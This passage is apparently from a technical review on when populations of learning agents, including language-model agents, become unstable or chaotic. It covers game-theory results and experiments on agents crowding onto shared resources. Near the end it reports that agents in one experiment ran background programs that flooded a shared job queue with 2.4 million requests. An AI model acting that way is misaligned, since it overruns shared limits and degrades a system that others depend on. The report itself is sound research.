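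Beyond the limit, however, forgetting can make the behaviour predictable. For any α above zero, if b lies between (1 − α)/(2 − α) and 1/(2 − α), almost every starting point leads to a two-step cycle when a is large enough. If b is outside that range, the system still becomes chaotic when a is large enough. For b = 0.7, agents have to discard more than 57 per cent of the past each day to avoid chaos in very large populations. In simulations with b = 0.4, chaos began at a much larger a when α was 0.25 than when α was zero, and chaos never appeared when α was 0.5.

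The agents don't reach equilibrium in either case. If they forget anything, no pair of roads is stable above a certain value of a. But agents with full memory can settle at any value of a if one road is sufficiently better than the other.

### Chaos without a crowd

In congestion games, a small enough learning rate always restores stability. Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* that this is not true of zero-sum games. They studied multiplicative weights and related rules, which are called "no-regret" because a player's average result approaches that of the best single action in hindsight when the learning rates are suitably chosen. At any constant learning rate, these rules are chaotic even for two players in Matching Pennies.

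The proof uses each player's running total of what every action would have earned. The volume of a small region of starting totals grows exponentially as the game goes on, so nearby starting points must separate. The time for a tiny gap to double is at most proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the learning rate. Learning ten times more slowly can therefore make the divergence take about a hundred times longer, but can't prevent it. The result also holds for slowly falling learning rates and for networks of zero-sum games with any number of players.

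This chaos doesn't require a minimum level of crowding, because it comes from the players' opposed interests. It occurs in their running totals, which can differ greatly while their behaviour looks the same. A player whose total for heads is far ahead will almost always show heads, and doubling the lead barely changes that. The difference becomes visible later, when the opponent's response has erased the smaller lead and the player switches to tails sooner than it would have with the larger one.

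## When adding agents does not destabilise learning

Cheung and Piliouras's theorem assumes that players never forget anything. If players instead forget a little and learn gradually, two of them playing Matching Pennies settle at the equilibrium, and so does a network of any size in which every linked pair plays such a game. Several other results also show that adding agents does not by itself cause instability. Some depend on who affects whom, others on the order in which agents move or on how their payoffs are related.

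### Learners on a network

In the random games of Sanders and colleagues, every player's payoff depends on what all the others do. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that interact only with their neighbours in a network. Each agent plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, uses the same mixed strategy in all of them, and earns the sum of the payoffs.

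The agents use a simple form of Q-learning, which is experience-weighted attraction with rescaled scores:

Q_i(t + 1) = (1 − α)·Q_i(t) + α·(expected payoff of action i in round t)

An agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q_i/T). The exploration rate T, which equals α/β in the earlier notation, sets how random the agent's choices are.

If the agents settle, each score equals the action's actual payoff. This state is a quantal response equilibrium, in which every agent favours its better actions but still sometimes takes worse ones. As T approaches zero, the state approaches a Nash equilibrium, and at very large T the agents choose almost at random.

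Exploration acts as damping, as forgetting did in the random games. Hussain and colleagues proved that if T is high enough, gradual learning leads to a single quantal response equilibrium from any starting point. When every link carries the same game, it is enough that

T > ½·S·L.

L describes the network. It is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that has a 1 for every linked pair of agents and a 0 for every other pair. S, the "intensity of identical interests", describes the game. It depends on a second matrix, which contains the sum of the two players' payoffs for each combination of actions. S is the largest factor by which multiplying a vector by this second matrix can increase the vector's length.

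For example, suppose two linked agents each earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. Their payoffs add up to 2 when they match and 0 otherwise, so S = 2 and the condition becomes T > L. The table below gives the result for 101 agents. For comparison, its last column shows where random choice actually becomes stable in this game, which can be calculated directly.

| Network of 101 agents | Exploration rate that guarantees convergence | Actual boundary in the matching game |
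|---|---|---|
| Ring (two neighbours each) | 2 | 1 |
| Star (one hub, 100 others) | 10 | 5 |
| All connected | 100 | 50 |

On a ring, the bound is still 2 with a thousand agents, because each agent has only two neighbours. In the star, a disturbance at the hub reaches 100 agents, and all 100 send it back. It grows a hundredfold in two passes, or tenfold per pass, so L is 10.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the matching game, agents need only half as much exploration as the bound requires. With less than that, random choice becomes unstable, but the agents don't become chaotic. There are then at least two stable outcomes, one for each action that everybody might favour.

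Hussain and colleagues also give a separate condition for each agent, which covers networks with different games on different links. An agent's T must exceed its number of neighbours times the largest change that one neighbour can cause in the payoff of any of its actions. In the star, T must exceed 100 for the hub and 1 for each of the other agents.

### What exploration costs

Suppose all 101 agents are connected to one another, T is 100, and 100 of the agents choose the same action. The remaining agent would match them only 73 per cent of the time. On a ring with T = 2, an agent whose two neighbours agree would also match them 73 per cent of the time. The two populations explore equally relative to the total payoff at stake. The fully connected one needs a larger T only because each agent plays 100 games instead of two. If agents divided their total payoff by their number of neighbours,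 a T above 1 would be enough in both cases.

More exploration also moves play away from Nash equilibrium. If one of two actions earns 1 more than the other, an agent with T = 1 takes the worse one 27 per cent of the time and so loses 0.27 per round on average. At T = 10 it loses 0.48, nearly the 0.5 it would lose by choosing at random. Hussain and colleagues derived an exact formula for this loss at any quantal response equilibrium. The loss is zero when random choice is itself a Nash equilibrium, as in the matching game, but the agents then match only half the time, although they could always match.

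One proposed method starts with enough exploration to guarantee convergence and then reduces it. At each stage, a central coordinator lowers the exploration rate, T, for the agent with the most to gain from changing its strategy, and stops when play no longer settles. In tests on 500 randomly generated ring networks of 15 agents, this brought play closer to Nash equilibrium. The coordinator must be able to see every agent's strategy and set every agent's exploration rate.

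### Measuring the boundary as networks grow

Hussain and colleagues simulated Q-learning in two variants of rock-paper-scissors and recorded the smallest T at which play settled from all ten starting points they tried. This value did not change as they added agents to a ring. It rose in proportion to n when all agents were connected, and more slowly in a star. It also rose more slowly in the nearly zero-sum variant (S of about 0.05) than in the other (S of 2).

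The growth is proportional to n, which is faster than the square-root-of-n growth that random games produce. Every linked pair played the same game, so the neighbours' influences probably added up, as they do for the outlier eigenvalue in May's model, instead of cancelling.

Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, applied the random-game method to networks. They gave every agent the same number of neighbours and drew the payoffs for each link at random, with a correlation Γ between −1 (zero-sum) and 0 (unrelated). As in the earlier work, they averaged over all such games in the limit of many actions. The total number of agents does not appear in the resulting stability condition, only the number of neighbours. For unrelated payoffs, the condition works out as

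T > √(e × number of neighbours),

in units in which each neighbour adds a variance of 1 to the payoffs of an agent's actions. The boundary is 2.3 on a ring of any size and 16.5 for 101 connected agents.

The second figure equals the threshold √(e(n − 1)) for one large random game with 101 players, but the units differ. In that game the total spread of payoffs stays at 1 as players join, whereas on a network it grows with each neighbour an agent has. If agents on a network kept their total spread at 1, the boundary would stay at √e, or about 1.65, however many neighbours they had. In the single large game, by contrast, each new player can change a player's payoffs as much as each existing player can.

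The experiments testing the theory sampled 50 games for each setting, with 50 actions per agent, and ran Q-learning for 75,000 steps. On rings, the exploration level at which every game settled was the same for all population sizes tested. In fully connected networks, it rose with the number of agents. In a separate run with 50 agents playing a variant of rock-paper-scissors, an exploration level (T) of about 0.3 was enough for learning to settle on the ring, while the fully connected network needed a much higher level.

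This condition is necessary for stability but, unlike the earlier ones, not sufficient, so a population that meets it could still fail to settle. Hussain and Belardinelli also note that they may have counted slowly converging runs as failures. They checked for repeating cycles, but point out that a run that neither settled nor visibly repeated was not necessarily chaotic.

### Taking turns

Even when every player affects every other, learning can depend on the order in which they move. Suppose A and B play Matching Pennies, where A wants the coins to match and B wants them to differ. A third player, C, controls a switch. C leaves it off while the coins differ but wants it on when they match. Once the switch is on, B also wants the coins to match.

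If the players take turns in the order A, B, C, C's turn always comes just after B has made the coins differ, so C never touches the switch, and A and B cycle forever. If a randomly chosen player moves each time, C will eventually get a turn while the coins match. C then turns the switch on, and nobody wants to move again.

*Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) gives a three-player game with the same property and shows that large random games typically behave this way. Players move one at a time, each switching to the best action given what the others are doing. About 63 per cent of large random games have a pure Nash equilibrium. When three or more players moved in random order, they reached one in nearly all of those games. With a fixed rotation, the share of games in which players reach one falls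 towards zero as more players join.

A fixed rotation fails because the players cannot leave a cycle once they enter it. If a player faces the same actions by the others as on an earlier turn, it makes the same choice, and so does everyone after it. The players must therefore find an equilibrium before any player faces the same situation twice. If each of n players has k actions, a player can face M = k^(n−1) different situations. As in the birthday problem, a repeat becomes likely after about √M rounds. Each move has about a 1/M chance of landing on an equilibrium, so the chance of finding one in time is very roughly √M/M, or 1/√M.

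Heinrich and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds around this estimate. When each player has two actions, the upper bound is about 3.5 per cent for 30 players and below 0.2 per cent for 40. Simulations with two, three and four players already showed this decline.

Players who move in random order can leave a cycle whenever one of them prefers an action outside it. They keep cycling only in a trap, which is a set of action combinations that no player's best response leads out of. Traps are rare in large games because each additional player may have a best response that leads out. With two actions per player, the smallest trap is a cycle of four combinations, and every player outside the cycle must have no reason to switch in any of the four. With ten players, there are on average about three such traps per ten million random games, compared with one pure equilibrium per game.

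*Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games* (Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong, 2024) proves that when each player has two actions and there are many players, random-order play almost certainly reaches a pure equilibrium before any trap, even if some payoffs are tied. Ties also make equilibria far more common. If each payoff is a win or a loss with equal probability, a game with 100 players has about 1.5¹⁰⁰ pure equilibria, or 4 × 10¹⁷. The figure of 37 per cent for games without a pure equilibrium therefore depends on the assumption that players are never indifferent.

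### When more players help

In their work on game connectivity, Johnston and colleagues explain why random order also succeeds with more than two actions. In a large game, many players would like to move from a typical combination, and players can also arrive at it from many others. Best responses can therefore take players between nearly all such combinations. The equilibria and the few unusual combinations connect to this large group.

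Hart and Mas-Colell proved that when players know only their own preferences and everyone's last move, no learning rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Their counterexample contains a cycle in which exactly one player wants to change its move at each point. Johnston and colleagues point out that such cycles are extremely rare in games with many players, which limits the theorem's relevance to large populations.

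Learning is less likely to reach a pure equilibrium with two players than with more. When only two play, moving in random order amounts to taking turns with delays, so it doesn't help them escape a cycle. Heinrich and colleagues found that their chance of reaching a pure equilibrium is about √(π/k), or roughly a quarter with 50 actions each. With a third player, it rises to about 63 per cent. In their paper on games with many actions, Johnston and colleagues calculated the share of games with a pure equilibrium that lack the paths needed to reach it. As the number of actions grows, this share approaches 1.3 per cent for three players and 0.002 per cent for four.

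No one needs to assign the agents turns if each reconsiders with some fixed probability in every round and otherwise repeats its last action. Several may then move at once, but eventually they will move one at a time along one of the paths to an equilibrium.

However, this may take a very long time, which Johnston and colleagues expect to grow exponentially with the number of players. Forty players with two actions each have about a trillion combinations. If a population needed that many moves to find the only equilibrium, it would take 35 years at a thousand moves per second. With win-or-lose payoffs, about one combination in 100,000 is an equilibrium, so the search should be much shorter. Heinrich and colleagues also found a trade-off between rotation and randomness in three-player games. Longer random sequences of turns led to an equilibrium more often, but the successful runs took longer.

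### Payoffs that settle at any size

Congestion games belong to a wider class called potential games, in which a single quantity improves whenever any one player improves its own payoff. In the matching game on a network, this quantity is the number of linked pairs that match. If players move one at a time and only when they gain, no combination of choices can occur twice, so play must stop at a pure equilibrium. This holds for any number of players, whether they move in a fixed rotation or a random order.

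Convergence in potential games can also be fast. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, a 2026 paper, cites a proof by Swenson, Murray and Kar that best-response learning approaches a pure equilibrium at an exponential rate in almost every potential game. Johnston and colleagues show that potential games are extremely rare among random games with many players. But people choose the rules of markets and computer networks rather than drawing them at random, and congestion games, one class of potential games, describe traffic on both roads and data networks.

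The two-road example showed that a potential game can become chaotic if everyone reacts in the same step. Whether this happens depends on how similar the players are. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies what happens when all players switch to their best responses at once. It proves that two players with many actions almost always end up in a two-step cycle between two equilibria, like people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. In simulations with three or more players, play usually reached an equilibrium quickly, and the probability of this approached one as the number of actions grew. The same patterns appeared when payoffs were highly correlated but not identical.

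Random payoffs probably help here because they give the players different reasons to move. By contrast, vans choosing between two roads all face the same delays, so they leave the crowded road together.

Pairwise zero-sum games are stable for the opposite reason. The two payoffs on every link sum to zero, so S = 0. Under the condition of Hussain and colleagues, gradual learners therefore settle at any positive T, even if every agent is connected to every other. Each agent's influence on another comes back to it with the opposite sign, as with the follower and the contrarian, and exploration damps the remaining motion.

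This protection weakens gradually as the payoffs move away from exactly zero-sum. With S = 0.05, the bound on T is 0.05 for a ring of any size, but 2.5 for 101 agents that are all connected to one another.

Stability also depends on agents learning in small steps. In Matching Pennies with stakes of 1 and T = 0.5, the equilibrium is stable for two players only if they replace less than 40 per cent of each score per round. If a hub plays against 100 others, the limit is 0.5 per cent. Agents that update their scores in large steps can therefore become unstable as they gain opponents, even in a game where gradual learning is always stable.

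### Everyone reacting to everyone at once

Sanders and colleagues found that learners were less likely to settle when games had more players. Heinrich and colleagues found that even with more players, most games settled when players moved in random order. Both studies drew payoffs at random and independently, so their games can be identical, and the number of players can't explain the different results.

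The findings of growing instability all assume that every agent reacts to every other agent in the same step, and that each newcomer adds its influence without weakening anyone else's. Chotibut and colleagues make the same assumption about traffic. By contrast, agents on a ring react to only two others, and agents that take turns at random don't all react at once. In pairwise zero-sum games, every agent still reacts to every other, but their reactions oppose each other.

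Another difference is that Sanders and colleagues asked whether smoothly changing strategies settle within 500,000 steps, while the results on random order concern whether players ever reach a pure equilibrium. Learners that forget slowly should also stay at such an equilibrium if they came close enough, but it may be one combination of actions among billions. The same population could therefore fluctuate for as long as anyone observes it and still eventually reach a stable state.

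For AI agents, whether the premise holds depends on how the system is designed. It holds in a marketplace where every selling agent reads all the listings and reprices on the hour, if each new listing makes the agent react more strongly. It fails if each agent follows only a few rivals and reprices at random times.

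## Whether diverse strategies steady or unsettle a population

Even when all agents react to one another in the same step, they may react alike or differently. People use "diverse" for at least three properties, which complicates the expectation one might have that a varied population is steadier than a uniform one. Agents can have varied effects on one another, which May's σ measures. They can respond differently to the same signal, as when some drivers leave a crowded road and others stay. Or they can run on different underlying models, such as language models from different companies. Having one of these properties doesn't guarantee another, since copies of one model can make different choices and models from different companies can make the same choice.

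### Why similar agents move together

Suppose that n agents each request a shared resource with probability q, and that ρ is the correlation between any two agents' requests. Total demand averages nq, however similar the agents are. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive its variance:

n·q(1 − q)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent agents. The term (n − 1)ρ appears because each agent's choice is correlated with those of the n − 1 others.

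With 100 agents and q = 0.5, demand averages 50. Its standard deviation is 5 if the agents are independent, 16.5 if ρ = 0.1, and 50 if ρ = 1, when either all 100 request or none do.

A public signal that each agent follows only 66 per cent of the time is enough to produce a correlation of about 0.1 between their choices, if the signal is "request" half the time and "hold back" the other half. A resource that can serve 60 agents would then overload in about 44 per cent of rounds, compared with about 2 per cent if the agents chose independently.

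Similarity also matters more as a population grows. The standard deviation grows as √n without correlation, but with any fixed positive correlation it eventually grows in proportion to n, much as the outlier eigenvalue outgrows the disk in May's model.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. At ρ = −0.01, the standard deviation for 100 agents falls from 5 to 0.5. If 50 agents always do the opposite of the other 50, total demand never changes, even though the agents within each half all act alike. Demand is therefore steadiest when agents offset one another, which different strategies alone don't ensure.

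The formula covers only fluctuations around the average. Even fully independent agents will overload a resource if q is too high. A large variance isn't evidence of chaos, since it could come entirely from a noisy public signal.

### The El Farol bar

The economist Brian Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994) contains the best-known example of how thinking alike can be self-defeating. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They know only past attendance, not what the others will do. Any forecast they all share proves wrong, because everyone goes if they expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they expect a crowd.

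In Arthur's simulations, each person had several forecasting rules, drawn at random from a pool of several dozen. One rule predicted the same attendance as last week, another the average of the past four weeks, and another the attendance of five weeks ago. Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance converged to 60. About 40 per cent of the forecasts in use were above 60 and 60 per cent below, but the set of rules in use kept changing. Weekly attendance never settled, even though the simulation contained no randomness after the rules were assigned. Regular cycles didn't last, because people whose rules fit a cycle acted on those forecasts and broke the cycle.

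Arthur leaves open what would happen if everyone had the same rules. One can work out how differences between people affect stability in a simplified version of his bar. Suppose that 50 people is a comfortable crowd, that everyone expects last week's attendance to repeat, and that each week a random half of the people reconsider whether to go while the rest do what they did before.

If everyone's limit is exactly 50 and 70 people attend one week, everyone in the half that reconsiders stays home the next week, leaving 35. The week after that, everyone who reconsiders comes, making about 68. Attendance ends up alternating between about 33 and 67.

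If people's limits instead range evenly from 25 to 75, attendance starting at 70 goes to 40, then 55, then 47.5, and settles at 50. The average limit is still 50, but people no longer all change their minds at once when attendance passes it. Each extra person in the bar puts off two others, and only one of those two is reconsidering that week.

But varied limits don't always steady a population. If everyone reconsiders every week, the same population goes from 70 to 10 to 100 and then swings between empty and full.

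### The minority game

In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned Arthur's problem into the minority game, which is simple enough to analyse mathematically. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Everyone sees which side won in each of the last m rounds, so there are 2^m possible histories. A strategy is a table that lists a side for every history. Each player receives two or more strategies at random and always uses the one that would have won most often so far.

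Moro's introduction to the subject, *The Minority Game*, describes how the fluctuations depend on 2^m/n, the ratio of available information to the number of players. It compares these fluctuations with those produced by players who toss coins.

| Rounds remembered by 301 players | Ratio 2^m/n | Fluctuations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.013 | Much larger than with coins |
| 7 | 0.43 | Smaller than with coins, near the minimum |
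| 15 | 109 | About the same as with coins |

This happens because only about 2^m strategies differ substantially from one another. When players far outnumber these strategies, many players have nearly the same best strategy and move as a crowd. At intermediate ratios, another group uses the opposite strategies and offsets the crowd, like the two halves of 50 above. At very high ratios, strategies hardly overlap, so players act almost independently.

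With memory fixed, adding players can at first make the game steadier than if everyone chose by coin toss, and later make it much less steady. With a memory of seven rounds, the game is steadiest at roughly 250 to 400 players. Beyond that, the number of players outgrows the variety of possible responses.

In the crowded region, the size of the fluctuations also depends on the strategies' starting scores, according to *Physics and Complexity* (2012). Two populations with the same players and rules can therefore behave differently in the long run.

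Moro reports Andrea Cavagna's finding that the average fluctuations stay the same when all players see the same random numbers in place of the real history. A longer memory therefore does not help by letting players predict better. The fluctuations depend on everyone reacting to the same signal, and on whether their strategies respond to it in different ways. The regular patterns that appear in attendance when memory is short do need real feedback, because they disappear when the history is false.

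### Better models that think alike

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had groups of 11 language-model agents play the minority game, with a memory of three rounds. Some agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Eleven copies of Flash-Lite fluctuated exactly as much as coin tossers, and the correlation between their choices was zero. For eleven copies of Pro, the correlation was 0.16 and the variance was 2.59 times that of coin tossers, close to the 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6 that the variance formula predicts. Each population used a single model, so sharing a model doesn't by itself make agents move together.

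In mixed groups, the correlation between Pro agents was between 0.22 and 0.25. Agents gained 1 point for winning a round and lost 1 for losing. A single Pro agent lost an average of 0.13 points per round, while the Flash-Lite agents lost 0.25. When six of the eleven agents ran on Pro, the Pro agents lost 0.46 and the Flash-Lite agents 0.13. In Challet and Zhang's *On the Minority Game*, players with longer memories always take advantage of those with shorter ones, but the Pro agents' advantage disappeared once there were two of them. The experiment was a small pilot with one pair of models and at most three runs per setting, and the single Pro agent's advantage was well within the noise.

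*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross and So, 2026) found that language models' behaviour in simulated financial markets becomes more correlated as the models become more capable. Adding more models reduced market risk when their shared reasoning was accurate, but their similarity was harmful when they all relied on the same misinformation. Correlation also limits how much risk can average out in a larger population. If each agent has a 50% chance of making a given choice (q = 0.5) and the correlation between any two agents' choices is 0.1 (ρ = 0.1), the share making that choice has a standard deviation of at least about 16 percentage points, however many agents there are.

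### Seven small models and a scarce resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested several kinds of diversity and learning in a similar contest. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource with capacity for K agents at once, where K ranged from 1 to 6. The agents ran on old language models with at most 410 million parameters, small enough that they might fit in a cheap device.

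Each round, a model reads recent demand as a string of digits and predicts the next digit. A program outside the model converts this prediction into the probability that there will be room. Each agent also has a "disposition" between 0 and 1. At 1 it requests with that probability, at 0 it does the opposite, and in between it mixes the two. If demand is no more than K, the agents that requested win a point and the others lose one. If demand exceeds K, the agents that held back win.

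Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Population |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent random requests with probability K/n |
| 2 | Identical models with adaptive dispositions |
| 3 | Different models, all with disposition 1 |
| 4 | Different models with different, adaptive dispositions |
| 5 | As level 4, but agents also form groups ("tribes") |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 and simulated levels 3 to 5, using 20 random seeds of 500 rounds at each capacity. When the resource was scarce, level 1 overloaded it least and level 2 most. At capacities of K = 4 and above, levels 4 and 5 overloaded it least. The crossover came near K/n = 0.5, and Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents. He concludes that sophistication hurts when resources are scarce and helps when they are plentiful.

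The comparison favours the simplest population, because its agents are given the access probability K/n, which matches their average demand to the capacity. The other agents know neither K nor n. Their rewards also don't discourage overload, since an agent that holds back wins whenever the system overloads. At K = 1, agents at level 5 that followed their models' predictions won 84 per cent of the time, while the system overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds.

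Coin tosses alone produce a similar reversal. At levels 4 and 5, the starting dispositions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so if the models' predictions agree, the average probability of requesting is exactly one half, whatever they predict. The table shows how often seven coin-tossing agents would overload the resource.

| Capacity K | Coins matched to capacity (q = K/7) | Fair coins (q = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
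| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins do worse up to K = 3 and better from K = 4, with no language models, learning or diversity involved. They do better at high capacities only because they leave much of the resource unused. Johnson likewise reports that at level 5 average demand stayed around 3 or 4 when capacity was higher. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about diversity, because it could reflect an average demand of about half the population.

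The difference between levels 4 and 5 is more informative. At K = 2, grouping reduced the overload rate by about 12 percentage points. The agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own, which limited how many could move together. When the resource was plentiful, grouping made overload slightly more common. However, an outside layer of code, rather than the agents themselves, forms the groups based on the agents' dispositions and past performance, and Johnson leaves open whether real devices would develop anything equivalent.

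These results don't show chaos, because Johnson measured how often demand exceeded capacity, not whether nearly identical starting states diverge. The matched coins overload the resource in about a third of rounds even though they are not unstable.

### Larger models and too many requests

Mori and Johnson ran a similar contest with larger commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told the agents both the number of agents, n, and the capacity, K. With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. Independent agents that each requested with probability K/n would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent. Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to models that reason alike, but caution that their 43 runs also differed in prompts and other settings, so model size may not explain the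 gap.

The data on three agents with a capacity of one suggest a simpler cause. In each run, all three agents had the same personality prompt.

| Prompt given to all three agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Follows trends | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

The choices in these groups were no more correlated than independent coin tosses by Mori and Johnson's measure, although it counts an agent that never changes its choice as uncorrelated with the others. Three independent agents that each requested 80 per cent of the time would overload the resource in 90 per cent of rounds. The optimists therefore seem to have failed mainly because they all requested too often, and less because their requests rose and fell together. Making their choices more random without lowering their average request rate wouldn't have helped much. The contrarians also show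 that prompting agents to be different doesn't produce variety when every agent receives the same prompt.

### Nine agents and an idle server

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) isolated the effect of similar responses more cleanly. Each of its 16 agents had one job to complete on either of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two.

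In a preliminary test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, every agent could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 agents chose server A, which accepted six. The ten rejected agents all switched to server B, which accepted two, and the remaining eight all returned to A. This happened in all 12 groups and is the same overshooting as on the two roads. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the group finished sooner.

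In the main experiment, server A failed and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. The researchers set up the last round so that nine agents remained, and all of them read that a request to A had just succeeded. The group could complete eight jobs if, for example, seven agents chose A and two chose B.

Ezaki and colleagues tested five models. Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 sent nearly every valid request to A. They completed about six jobs and left B idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent about two thirds of its requests to the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs on average. All the agents had correct evidence that A was working. Sol and Opus used more extensive reasoning than the others, but that didn't solve the problem, and neither did telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents remained.

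The researchers then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1, without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. The two conditions used the same prompts overall and differed only in how the researchers divided them among groups.

| Average jobs completed, of a possible 8 | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
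|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Across all groups, Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to A when group members shared a number and 158 when they had different numbers. These nearly equal totals don't show that members of the same group tended to choose alike when they shared a number, whereas choices varied within each group when the numbers differed.

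Different inputs helped only when the model used them, and Haiku chose A every time, whatever number it received. Even if every agent independently picks A with the best possible probability, about 74 per cent, the group completes only 7.4 jobs on average, because the number of agents choosing each server varies by chance. To complete eight reliably, the agents need choices that offset one another, for instance through assigned roles.

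Nor does unanimity always waste capacity. When only six jobs remained, Haiku again sent them all to A, and A completed them all.

### Eighteen agents with one idea

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar behaviour where agents had far more than two options. In an early version of an experiment on building a computer game together, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same moment. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to create something impressive, over half of the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself,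 and those working on similar projects ran into similar failures.

According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their context, surrounding software and model. Agents that share all three will make similar choices, including the same mistakes. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to be less uniform, because their contexts will differ and they won't all run on Claude.

In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. The agents set up background programs that submitted requests 30 times per second. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

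The flooded queue is weaker evidence about the effects of similarity than the branch names are. An agent that submits more often is more likely to get its job accepted, whatever the others do, so quite different agents might also have flooded the queue. Anthropic reports no comparison with a mixed population. A cap on each agent's requests would directly address the incentive to submit more often, and Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules.

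### Which kind of diversity helps

Varied responses help when an option becomes worse as more agents choose it, but they hurt when agents need to agree. The 30 agents' choice of the same branch name was a problem only because each was creating its own branch. If they had been trying to work on one common branch, independently choosing the same name would have let them do so without having to discuss it.

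Mixing different underlying models helps if they favor different options in the decision they face. The server experiment lets us estimate this effect because, in the last round, every model received the same prompt and no agent could see the others' current choices. A group made up of Luna, Sol, Haiku and Opus would still send almost every job to A, even though the models come from two companies. Replacing three of the nine agents with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would raise the expected number of completed jobs to about 7.7, which is more than any of the five models achieved alone and more than the best that nine identical agents could expect by choosing independently. The gain comes from Gemini's preference for B, which leads to poor results when all nine agents share it.

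In May's model, varied effects between members destabilise a population if everything else stays the same. They are still less dangerous than uniform effects that reinforce each other, because effects of opposite sign largely cancel. Giving agents different responses to one another would help in this way only if it made some of their effects opposite in sign to others. If half the agents reacted with +0.02 and half with +0.08, a collective movement would grow or fade at about the same rate as if they all reacted with +0.05.

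## Whether groups of language-model agents amplify small differences

The experiments with servers and shared resources recorded how often agents crowded together but did not test for chaos. That test requires starting two copies of a group from almost the same state and measuring the distance between them after every round. If the logarithm of that distance rises in a straight line, the slope estimates the Lyapunov exponent.

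### Why text makes the test hard

The starting point of an equation can be shifted by a millionth, but the smallest change to a text is one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compares pairs of runs of a single reasoning model. The distance between the two runs' internal states shrank while they produced the same tokens, then jumped when one token differed. These jumps leave no steady growth rate to measure, and the paper concludes that discrete tokens rule out a robust overall estimate of the exponent. A deterministic model with a limited context also has only finitely many possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself. Strictly speaking, it cannot be chaotic, and researchers can only look for growth in differences over a limited time.

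Noise can also make two runs differ, even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token. Computers round when they add, so a sum depends slightly on the order of addition. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) points out that the result can vary between machines.

The answer also depends on how one measures distance. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. The agents kept using new words, so judged by vocabulary, the conversations would seem to keep moving away from their starting point. Measured by meaning, they soon stopped moving away, and separate runs stayed fairly close together. This doesn't exclude chaos, because chaos can occur within a small region, and Kong and colleagues averaged over blocks of ten rounds, which could hide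 changes within each block.

Finally, most experiments are short and their outputs are bounded. If committees divide their support among three options, the distance between two committees can't exceed √2 (about 1.4). A gap that starts at 0.1 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per round would reach that limit in about five rounds, so a line fitted over more rounds would understate the growth. Rudd-Jones and colleagues estimated exponents for their small neural networks from single long runs, by finding moments when the system returned close to an earlier state and tracking how the two stretches then separated. A 20-round conversation contains few such moments.

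### Chaos in a single model's loop

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed a language model's output back into it without ever choosing a token. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one list of numbers. It then averages the numerical representations of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and this average becomes its next input. The input can therefore change by very small amounts, such as a millionth, which would be impossible if the model had to choose one token at each step.

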